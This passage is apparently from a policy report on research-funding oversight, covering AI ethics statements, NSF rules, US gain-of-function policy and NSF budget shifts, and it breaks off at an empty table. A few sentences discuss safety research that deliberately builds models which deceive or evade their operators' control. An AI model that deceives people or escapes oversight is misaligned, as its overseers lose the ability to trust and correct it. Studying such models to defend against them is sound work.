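*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, some by writing only "Not applicable". The figure was 25% for theory papers, which is understandable because NeurIPS had told theorists they could opt out. Authors also used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, though counting words is a crude measure. A few authors took the task seriously.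 The longest statement, 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

Most authors seem to have spent little time on their statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers in which most spent less than two hours and many saw the task as a burden. The official guidance also gave little detail, so some authors wrote about effects on society and others only about effects on their own field.

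In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the authors discussed negative effects on society. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical tests, answers "no" and explains that it discusses only the benefits. That seems harmless in this case, but a team with a dangerous tool could give the same answer.

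A later study suggests that objections at this stage rarely change the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, another AI conference, which publishes its reviews and rejected papers. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics, that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. They then compared the versions:

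| What the authors did about the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made no visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changed the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changed the methods, the procedures (such as consent or access to data), or both | 76 | 17% |

Some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. The 17% figure could be too low as a measure of the reviews' effect, because the study left out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned. It could also be too high, since some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons.

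This 17% isn't directly comparable with the 58% for Stanford's ESR, because the 17% counts visible changes and the 58% counts researchers who reported an influence. But the ESR has two clear advantages. Its panel comments before most of the work has begun, and researchers don't get their money until they have replied.

### From Stanford to a national law

The idea of a national rule gained support in 2022, when the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on responsible computing research. That August, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, whose Section 10343 covers all NSF-funded research, not just AI.

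The *Research ethics* section of the U.S. Code gave NSF's director 24 months to require that proposals include ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". Applicants may either describe foreseeable risks, including products that could cause significant harm by accident or on purpose, and how they will reduce them, or state that no such risks are apparent. The director must evaluate the answers, but they affect the award only as far as the director thinks necessary. The professor with the image software would probably have to discuss surveillance, while her colleague who proves theorems about sorting could state in one sentence that no risks are apparent.

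The section also directs NSF to fund research on the risks of the work it supports and on ways to reduce them. Some AI safety projects would clearly qualify. But Congress set no minimum, so NSF could comply with a few small grants.

The deadline passed on 9 August 2024. Eighteen days later, NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) asked the public how to carry out the section, with replies due in mid-November. NSF published a second notice in October, and AERA (2024), an association of education researchers, commented on 13 December, so NSF seems to have extended the deadline for replies.

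It is unclear whether NSF has gone any further. By July 2026 it had labelled its page about the request as archived. Its other recent changes have reduced review requirements. In 2025 it removed the special review criteria from Future CoRe and lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal.

Stanford HAI suggested a fairly simple way for NSF to comply. Applicants already explain under broader impacts how their work could benefit society, so NSF could also ask them how it might cause harm. Reviewers would judge how serious the harm could be, whether the plan includes a way to detect it, and whether the team is qualified to reduce it. For risky projects, NSF could add one or two experts to the existing panel, which Stanford HAI thought might take less time than a separate process. Adding experts to the panel was easier in 2024, before NSF let program officers skip panel discussions.

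### What a national rule would cost

Bernstein and colleagues don't report how many hours the panel or its staff spent. In an interview in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences), David Magnus, one of the review's founders, called scale the biggest challenge. He said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 35 or 40.

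This rough calculation uses Magnus's figure of 4,000. Suppose a funder receives that many computing proposals a year and wants to fund 500, about the number of awards NSF expects to make under Future CoRe. Assume that a statement takes an applicant two hours, near the top of what most NeurIPS authors spent, and that two reviewers then take an hour each to read the proposal and comment. Bernstein and colleagues think a quick first check could clear about half the projects, so the last row assumes that applicants answer a five-minute screening question and that half of the 500 likely winners need a full review.

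| Rule | Applicants' hours | Reviewers' hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes a statement, and reviewers read them all | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Everyone writes a statement, and reviewers read those of the likely winners | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Everyone answers the screening question, and only flagged likely winners write a statement and get a review | About 830 | 500 | About 1,330 |

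The hours per task are guesses, and the totals leave out discussions with applicants. Stanford's panel sent back 29% of seed proposals. If reviewers sent back the same share of the 500 likely winners, and each discussion took six person-hours, either of the less time-consuming rules would need another 870 hours.

Even the most expensive rule in the table would cost little compared with the grants. At $100 an hour, 16,000 hours come to $1.6 million, or about 0.6% of Future CoRe's yearly budget. Finding enough reviewers would be harder. Stanford had about 15 panel members for its 35 seed proposals, and each read roughly five. At that workload, 500 projects would need more than 200 panel members who understand both computing and its effects on society.

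Under the second rule, applicants who don't win a grant do most of the extra work. Asking only likely winners for a statement avoids this, and section 10343 may allow it, since Congress wanted the information "prior to making the award". But by then the team has already designed the project. Stanford asks for the statement with the application so that researchers think about risks earlier.

A more serious weakness of the cheapest rule is that it relies on applicants to recognise their own risks. In Stanford's first year, panel members found new risks even in 18 of the 25 seed projects they cleared immediately. A funder could reduce this problem by having a trained staff member spend ten minutes on each of the 500 likely winners, which would add only about 83 hours of work.

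Training could cost less than reviewing every project. FASEB (2024), a federation of biology societies, proposed that NSF add modules on ethical and social considerations to its training in responsible research, and suggested that the main researchers on a grant could be required to complete the training. A course can teach researchers which questions to ask, but nobody then checks how they answer them for a particular project.

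### Whether the statements become a formality

Researchers who have to write about risk in every proposal may learn to write whatever gets the proposal approved. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ordinary ethics approval has already become a "tick box" exercise for some. When Britain's engineering research council asked nanoscience applicants for a list of risks, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society, according to Prunkl and colleagues' *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Applicants can now ask a chatbot for a plausible page about risks, so a well-written statement is weaker evidence that anyone has thought about them.

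Early applicants to Stanford University's ethics review often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the review asked them to state what they would do about each risk. Its form for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, gives examples. If employers might use a sensor for surveillance, the team could promise to keep all the data on the user's own device. Such a promise is harder to fake than a statement of concern because someone can later check whether the team kept it.

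One risk of providing examples is that applicants can copy them. Most of the researchers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed wanted more guidance, but one worried that more guidance would turn the statement into a template. An earth scientist valued a panel that answered like people rather than officials. When the panel asked about nearby indigenous communities, it accepted the explanation that its question didn't fit how sea levels change. But an engineer who went through several rounds called the last one "busy work" because the questions wouldn't change the research. NSF would struggle to have real conversations with 500 teams a year, so a national version would probably feel more like a form.

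The power to withhold money makes applicants take the questions seriously, but it makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful. Some engineers feared that a panel would block research because its results might be troubling, when that could be a reason to study the subject. A safety researcher who trains a model to deceive people, to test ways of detecting the deception, could easily alarm a panel that doesn't know the field. Bernstein and colleagues answer concerns about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is a good answer for one university's grants but a weaker one for a national funder such as NSF.

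A statement or a conversation has little effect if nobody checks what happens afterwards. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that new reviewers can't miss an unresolved problem. Dawson and colleagues recommend reviewing research both before and after it is done. The ESR planned to ask for updates in its grantees' annual reports. NSF could do the same with fairly little extra work, because its grantees already report every year and NSF delays their payments if they don't.

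## How funders review hazardous biology, and whether computing should follow

Stanford's panel asked for changes to some projects but eventually supported them all. American funders of biology apply a much stricter check to research on pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other organisms that cause disease). They can refuse to pay for an experiment because of what it might create, however good the science is.

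### From a pause to a ban

In gain-of-function research, biologists deliberately give a pathogen new abilities. If they learn which changes would let a bird flu virus spread between people, for example, health officials can watch for those changes in nature. But an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone could misuse the published results.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function projects on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

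The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a standing review. If an NIH institute wanted to fund work on an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread widely and make many people seriously ill, it had to send the project to a committee in the department. Over the next several years the committee reviewed only three projects and approved the first two, both on influenza. NIH staff chose which projects to send, so the low number could mean few projects were dangerous or that staff seldom referred them.

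In May 2024, the government combined this review with its older rules on dual-use research. Category 1 of the new policy covered experiments on listed agents and toxins that might produce one of nine outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. The university and the funding agency would oversee these experiments. Category 2 covered experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. These would also need a department-level review. Reason (2025), an American magazine, objected that funders such as NIH would still decide which experiments got the tougher scrutiny.

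NIH planned to start collecting the new paperwork on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the policy within 120 days. In June, NIH gave grantees less than two weeks to report affected work, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a University of Maine summary.

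The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal money for experiments that aim for, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include helping a pathogen spread, weakening a vaccine's protection, making a disease resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban can apply to any biological agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to judging the research's possible consequences.

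### One experiment under the new policy

Suppose a microbiologist wants to know how tuberculosis bacteria might become resistant to a new drug, so that doctors can use the drug in ways that delay resistance. Her experiment could produce bacteria that the drug no longer kills, which is one of the seven outcomes. The table shows who would make each decision.

| Stage | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
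| Planning | The microbiologist | She states in writing whether her project meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous research |
| Before she applies | She and a university committee of at least five people | They compare the risks and benefits, and a university official certifies the application |
| After she applies | The funding agency | It judges the science and looks for dangers that she and the university missed |
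| If the agency wants to fund her | She and the committee | They write a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which may change the experiment |
| Before the award | One national review body for all agencies | It recommends whether to fund the project, normally within 90 days |
| Award | The funding agency | It makes the final decision |
| During the project | The university committee | It checks at least once a year that she is following the plan |

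A researcher who discovers that her bacteria may meet the definition must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report a dangerous result, she could lose the grant and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their projects pose no such risk.

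The hardest decision is whether the project is "dangerous", which means no funding, or only "potentially" dangerous, which means a review. A project is dangerous if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and potentially dangerous if it poses a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. Two competent experts could easily disagree about which applies to the tuberculosis experiment. Reviewers must also judge whether resistant bacteria could seriously harm society, and weigh that against any help the research gives in developing medicines.

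The policy is also inconsistent about the purpose of her risk plan. In one place it allows potentially dangerous research after a review, but it defines the plan as a way to change the experiment so that nothing dangerous happens, not as "a plan on how to allow for" potentially dangerous research. She may therefore have to redesign the project, perhaps by using a less harmful relative of the bacterium, even if she could do the original version safely.

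The single national body partly addresses the complaint that funders reviewed their own projects. It must include experts in security, ethics and law enforcement as well as biology, and must publish its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. According to Reason, fully independent oversight, outside the department that pays for the research, would require an act of Congress.

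### Delays and disagreements

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national body and until 17 November to publish guidance for universities, although another passage in the policy gives them until January 2027. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an NIH notice to researchers, keeps every project NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still placed the policy under future changes and recorded no such requirements. So at the start of December, the microbiologist faced a ban whose definition nobody had explained in detail, and she probably had no working way to get her project approved.

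A broad rule can stop a lot of research. The earlier suspension paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics find the tuberculosis pauses hard to justify because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous. Most of these teams have probably waited well over a year, long enough for a doctoral student to have to change topic.

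Even supporters of strict rules disagree about the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, said it could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. These are predictions, and it will be hard to measure how many researchers avoid a subject, since there is no record of the applications they decide not to write.

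Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, defends the flexible definition, arguing that no list can cover every danger researchers might create. That seems right, but it also means more research has to be checked. Under a list, a biologist who studies a harmless soil bacterium knows that the rules don't apply to her. Now her university has to check all its life-science research, including work nobody thinks is risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*.

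NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a milder approach, with separate laboratory-safety rules that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Harvard's summary describes a tiered review, with stricter checks for greater risks.

### Biological AI models

The July policy counts bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, as life-science research. But it doesn't ban purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. If a team wants to make the agent it has designed, the project needs the same check as the tuberculosis experiment.

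A university could therefore use a federal grant to train an AI model that designs viruses, and the hazard review would begin only when somebody planned to build one of the viruses. The host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) says scientists have shown that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though the ones they made infect bacteria rather than people. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned in its AI Action Plan that AI could help people make harmful pathogens. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the subject.

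The government relies partly on a later check, made when a laboratory orders synthetic DNA, which it usually needs to turn a design into an organism. The seller can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Companies voluntarily developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), agencies would require researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy only from suppliers that screen.

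A newer national policy will replace that rule. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH told grantees on 13 November 2026 that they must start buying synthetic DNA from approved suppliers by July 2027, and the laboratory machines that make it by October 2027. The older requirements apply until then.

Leaving computational work alone makes some sense when there is a second check before anyone can build the organism. That check has gaps, because the condition applies only to people with federal grants, and a buyer with private money could look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Still, it gives somebody a chance to notice a dangerous order. Dangerous software usually has no such step. A program that breaks into computers works as soon as someone has written it, so a funder that waited for the physical stage would never review it.

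### What NSF checks now

NSF has no general review of whether a computing project could cause serious harm. The closest thing is its research security review, which mainly covers risks from foreign governments. In June 2024, NSF announced a framework for this review called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). It planned to try the framework on quantum research first and then extend it to other important technologies. The CHIPS and Science Act lists AI as one of these technologies.

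Under TRUST, NSF asks whether the researchers have jobs or funding that conflict with their duties, whether they have failed to disclose any jobs or funding, and whether the project has foreseeable national security uses. If it finds a problem, it can ask the university to reduce the risk. Harvard Medical School lists a presidential order that requires institutions with over $50 million in research funding to run a security programme, including cybersecurity and training on export controls.

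A security review could approve a dangerous project. Suppose an American professor with no foreign ties wants to build the first section's tool for automatically finding security holes in software. She has disclosed everything, and her laboratory is well protected. NSF might discuss the tool's military value, but it wouldn't necessarily consider whether criminals could use the tool once she published the code. A colleague with an undisclosed post at a foreign university would have much more trouble passing the review, even if his research were as harmless as proving theorems about sorting.

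The two reviews also call for different remedies. NSF can solve many security problems by changing who takes part or who sees the data. To make her tool safer, the professor might have to tell the software's makers first, delay publication, or leave out the part that turns a security hole into an attack. Horizon Europe's misuse check comes closer to the kind of review her tool would need.

### Why AI is harder to contain than a pathogen

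In July 2026 the US government stopped relying on a list of pathogens, largely because the danger depends on what an experiment does to them. This weakens part of the usual argument against copying biology, which is that computing has no equivalent of listing pathogens or inspecting laboratories. A computing funder could write a similar list of outcomes, such as making a model much better at cyberattacks or at avoiding its operators' control, but it would have the same trouble as the biologists in deciding what counts as a substantial risk.

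A bigger difference is that computing research is harder to inspect. A virus stays in a freezer in a particular room, where an inspector can check the locks and air filters. A trained model is a set of files that students can copy to another computer in minutes, and nobody can recall it after publication. An inspector could check a laboratory's passwords and network but could not find every copy.

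AI hazards also depend on scale. The same training method may be harmless in a small model and dangerous in a large one, so a proposal that describes only the method tells reviewers too little. One solution is to review only projects above a certain amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But few universities could reach that level. Even the two million GPU hours a year that UKRI's original call guaranteed its new AI lab would fall short. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is reasonable for a modern one:

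2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

That is under a third of the threshold, even if the lab used its whole allowance on one model. A limit this high would exempt almost every university grant. A much lower limit would include many ordinary projects and still miss some risky ones, because a team can take a capable open-weight model and train it a little further at low cost. A better trigger would be how capable the finished model would be compared with models anyone can already download. Reviewers would have to make this difficult prediction before the work starts.

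A system's risk also depends on how people use it. An AI agent that looks for security holes can do little damage in a copy of a company's network that is cut off from the internet, but with internet access it could attack strangers' systems. This is encouraging for hazard review because a funder can require isolation without banning the research.

The most serious problem is that companies pay for most work on the most advanced models, and a rule on public grants doesn't bind them. Biology has this problem to a lesser extent. In the July policy, the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop all dangerous privately funded research. It does require universities with federal life-science funding to report risky projects that somebody else pays for, and it warns other institutions that ignoring the rules may affect their chances of federal funding later. Such a warning works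 on a biology company that hopes for government contracts, but it would matter much less to a large AI company whose customers and investors pay for its research. If NSF refused a grant to study a dangerous ability, a company might do the same research anyway and publish less about it.

### When safety research is the hazard

An outcome-based rule would probably flag many safety projects. To find out whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, researchers have to ask it for that help and judge the answers. They may also try to get the model to perform at its best, because a test that underestimates its abilities would give false reassurance. The team then has a record of what the model can do and how to make it do so, which an attacker could use.

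Research on model organisms goes further because it deliberately produces a misbehaving model, which in biology would be called gain of function. The danger is small if the model is weak and stays in the laboratory, but it could be serious if researchers used a very capable model that could act on other computers. Accidents can also happen during testing, as they did in the incidents that preceded the increase in AISI's budget.

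By comparison, the professor's image software would give a reviewer little cause for alarm. A method that makes training twice as efficient would give even less, although it could help every company build more powerful AI. Checking each project for immediate hazards would therefore tend to delay safety research more than capability research. If the same funder also reserved money for safety research, it could end up delaying the additional projects that money supported. Something similar has already happened in biology, where at least some of the paused tuberculosis studies aimed to protect people from the disease.

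Exempting all safety research would be a mistake, because any team could then avoid review by relabelling its project. It would be better to have reviewers who know the subject and could see that it is reasonable to build a deceptive model with little knowledge of the world, but not an agent with unrestricted internet access. Some people in government have this expertise. Steph Guerra, the guest on RAND's podcast, previously worked at NIST, where she helped build the government's ability to test AI models for national security risks. CAISI could lend such experts to NSF, although companies want them too.

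### Whether a small review would be worth its cost

The best argument for hazard review in computing is that it could be very small. The 2017 framework led to three reviews in several years, while the 2026 policy requires checks on all life-science research at thousands of laboratories. A computing funder could choose a system much closer to the 2017 framework. Applicants would answer a short question about dangerous abilities, and specialists would review only proposals that were likely to be funded and raised a serious concern.

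A rough calculation suggests how much benefit specialist review would need to bring. Suppose NSF makes 500 awards a year under Future CoRe and sends 2% of them, or ten projects, to specialists. If each review takes 100 hours, including the applicants' time, the ten reviews cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour. An average award is worth $560,000 over three years, so if each project also starts three months late, the delay holds back about $47,000 of research per project, or $470,000 for all ten. This probably overstates the loss, since most of the work would still happen later.

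The total is $570,000. For the review to pay for itself by preventing $10 billion in damage, the threshold for severe harm in O'Brien and colleagues' survey:

necessary reduction in risk = $570,000 ÷ $10 billion ≈ 1 in 17,500 per year

That is a small number, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe might well accept it. But if the review frightened ten other teams a year into dropping useful projects of average size, the loss would rise by $5.6 million and the review would have to prevent a risk of about 1 in 1,600. The paperwork is cheap in either case, and most of the cost comes from good research that doesn't happen. A funder should therefore worry more about whether researchers can tell in advance what it will refuse than about the length of the form.

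The case against even a small review is that it may prevent almost nothing. University projects rarely produce abilities beyond those of the best commercial models, and a refused project could move to a company or another country. If the ten reviews cover work that adds nothing to what attackers can already download, the reduction in risk could be far below 1 in 17,500. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that reduction. The government also struggled to run its biology review on time, even though universities have had biosafety committees for decades. Computer science departments would have to create a review system from scratch.

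A reasonable compromise would be to review only projects that seem likely to give a model dangerous abilities beyond those of public models, or to let a model that already has such abilities act outside an isolated system. Reviewers would first try to make the project safer, for example with better isolation or delayed publication, and recommend refusal only if that failed. They would need a firm deadline. The biology policy sets 30 days for urgent projects, and most computing projects are urgent in this sense because AI changes quickly. If the reviewers missed the deadline, the funder could let the team begin the harmless parts of the work.

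NSF could try this kind of review for two or three years and publish how many projects it reviewed, changed and refused, and how long each decision took. It could also ask researchers anonymously whether they had dropped an idea because of the review. The answers would be imperfect, but biologists have argued about chilling effects for a decade with very little of this information.

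## What a new priority costs other research

A reserved share or a dedicated programme also has a more direct cost than a hazard review, because its money could otherwise be spent on something else. Critics of a safety mandate worry about *crowding out*, the loss of other public or private research when money or people move to the newly funded subject. NSF recently faced a similar situation when it set up a new directorate in 2022 and Congress then provided far less money than it had promised.

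### A new directorate in a flat budget

NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships funds small businesses and helps researchers turn discoveries into products. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $20 billion for it over five years, plus $61 billion for the rest of NSF. The act authorised $17.8 billion for NSF for 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion.

In *IMHO*, Widder (2026) calculates which parts of NSF paid for the new technology directorate. He has spent much of his career arguing for more NSF funding, so he isn't neutral, but his main comparison is simple. NSF's research account received $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, so any part of it that grew did so at the expense of another. The technology directorate grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%.

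Two sources support the starting figures. AERA's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* gives the same total for the account in 2024. In NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*, the 2024 budgets of the six directorates, excluding polar research, add up to $5.38 billion, and $860 million is 16% of that. The table below applies Widder's percentages to NSF's 2024 figures. He doesn't give separate percentages for computing or for mathematics and physical sciences, so they share a row that contains the rest of the $860 million.

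| Directorate | 2024 | Change by 2026 | Approximate change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | $618 million | +46% | +$283 million |
| Geosciences, without polar research | $1,017 million | −22% | −$224 million |
| Biology | $790 million | −27% | −$213 million |
| Engineering | $741 million | −17% | −$126 million |
| Social sciences | $290 million | −40% | −$116 million |
| Computing, and mathematics and physical sciences | $2,544 million | −7% | −$181 million |

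The technology directorate gained about a third of what the six older directorates lost, so the new priority explains at most about a third of their losses. Widder acknowledges that most of the other two-thirds went to polar research, the cost of running NSF, and a budget line called Integrative Activities.

The result depends heavily on the starting year. The technology directorate had about $880 million in 2023 and took the biggest cut in 2024, so much of its 46% rise was a recovery. Between 2023 and 2026 it grew by only about 2%. But the programmes that later formed the directorate had $369 million in 2021, so technology gained about $530 million between 2021 and 2026. The older directorates lost about $930 million, or 17%, over the same period, so the new directorate could account for more than half of that loss.

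Congress had tried to prevent this. In the final spending agreement for 2026, it said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six older directorates did. If Congress reserved a share for AI safety, it might add similar wording to protect other computer science, and this case suggests that the wording could fail. It also suggests that an agency might ignore a minimum for safety if Congress wrote it as an instruction in a yearly spending agreement. The genome project's 5% minimum, which held, was in a permanent law.

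### What computing lost

Computing seems to have done better than most subjects. All six directorates lost more than 5%, so computing lost at least $49 million of its $989 million, and mathematics and physical sciences lost at least $78 million. Together the two lost about $181 million. Allowing for rounding in the percentages, computing therefore lost between about $50 million and $120 million, or 5% to 12%. If technology explains a third of that loss, as it does for the six directorates together, the new priority cost computing between $17 million and $40 million a year.

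Official research and development statistics, which use a narrower definition, show a similar pattern for the previous year. *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research*, from NSF's statistics office (NCSES), puts computing at $910 million in 2024 and a preliminary $852 million in 2025. This 6.4% fall is slightly smaller than the 6.9% fall for NSF as a whole.

These losses are modest for a directorate but could be serious for a single competition. A $50 million cut to Future CoRe, for example, would eliminate about 90 average-sized awards. NSF may instead have taken the money from elsewhere in the directorate, such as education or computing facilities.

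The two directorates also differ in who receives their money. About 80% of NSF's money goes to colleges and universities, while 41% of the technology directorate's 2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law requires. Moving money from the computing directorate to the technology directorate therefore tends to take it away from universities. Reserving a share for safety research at universities would keep the money there, but it would still change who gets funded.

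### The dispute over X-Labs

NSF can also crowd out other research after it has divided its budget, by holding back money from ordinary grants to spend on something new. Several members of Congress suspect that it did this in 2026.

On 14 May, NSF announced X-Labs, a programme of $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The first topics are scientific instruments and quantum computing. The technology directorate manages the programme and pays teams as they reach agreed milestones. *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation* (Smith, 2026) reports that a team can get up to $1.5 million for planning and then up to $50 million a year. At $50 million, one team would cost as much as about 230 ordinary NSF grants.

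The case for funding research this way is reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* cites earlier focused research organisations, which have built tools and data that new fields can use. A university laboratory that depends on small grants would struggle to do this. The dispute is mostly about where the money comes from, since the 2026 spending law does not mention X-Labs.

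In June, Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3%. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs. In an internal memo, NSF told program officers to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the researchers.

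At a hearing in July, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whether nearly $1 billion was being diverted to a $1.5 billion project that his office supported. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports that he denied the allegations and said he didn't know the details of NSF's budget.

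The sum turned out to be larger. According to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), the New York Times reported on 2 October that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the money to invest in its own priorities, in line with the administration's wider plans. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* adds that two of the Times's sources named AI and quantum computing among those priorities.

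NSF has therefore confirmed that it moved money away from ordinary grants, but not that the money is for X-Labs. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because a programme of $1.5 billion over ten years needs an average of $150 million a year. It would use up $1.4 billion at once only if NSF set aside nearly the whole budget in advance. If a good part of the money goes to AI instead, some computer scientists could gain, though not necessarily those who lost grants.

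NSF can also still spend its 2026 research funds in 2027, and the White House budget office expected it to carry over about $1.7 billion, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*. Some of this could still pay for ordinary grants. But delay also does harm, because job candidates can't wait indefinitely. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) describes a University of Washington researcher who put off hiring a postdoctoral researcher because funding for the job had become uncertain.

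### Fewer grants, and an unsettled budget for 2027

By mid-September 2026, NSF had made 6,200 awards in the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) takes these figures from Grant Witness, which tracks federal awards. The money committed had fallen from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports a smaller drop for physics than for other fields in its directorate.

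New priorities do not explain the whole fall. New research grants had already dropped from 11,000 in 2024 to about 8,800 in 2025, but *Science* calculated that NSF's total spending on grants, fellowships and similar awards was about the same in both years, at $8.17 billion in 2025. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that NSF has also lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025. An agency with too few people to process proposals would make fewer awards even if nobody diverted any money.

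The budget for 2027 could make all of this better or much worse. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* gives the position in November 2026:

| Who proposed it | NSF's total for 2027 | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House committee | $7 billion | −20% |
| Senate committee | $8.83 billion | +1% |

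Congress had not agreed on a final figure when the foundation published its comparison, and a temporary spending law funded the government until 11 December. The committee also objects in the Senate version that the administration ignored the earlier limit on cuts to directorates.

For supporters of safety research, which of these budgets funds it may matter more than the share reserved for it. If Congress halved the computing budget, a tenth of it would equal a twentieth of the original. Being a named priority offers some protection. In its 2026 request, which Congress rejected, NSF proposed to cut computing by 65% and technology by 43%. But a 43% cut would still be severe for a field that had just hired its first students.

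### A reserved share in a flat budget and a growing one

The cost of a reserved share to other research is usually smaller than the share itself, because the funder already supports some safety work and may relabel some more:

new safety money = reserved sum − safety work it would have funded anyway − relabelled work

Suppose a funder has $1 billion a year for computing, about what NSF's computing directorate had in 2024. It spends 3% on safety, and a new rule reserves 10%. To meet the target, officials also count $20 million of ordinary projects as safety research, much as agencies did with nanotechnology. If the budget stays flat:

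$100 million − $30 million − $20 million = $50 million

Other research loses the same $50 million, enough for about 230 grants of NSF's average size. Relabelling the other $20 million changes the reported totals but not the funding anyone receives. Under honest accounting, safety would get another $20 million from other research, so researchers in other subjects have a reason not to complain about relabelling.

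The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets, assuming that safety would have kept its 3% without the rule.

| Change in the total budget | Reserved sum | New safety money | Other research, compared with last year | Other research, compared with having no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
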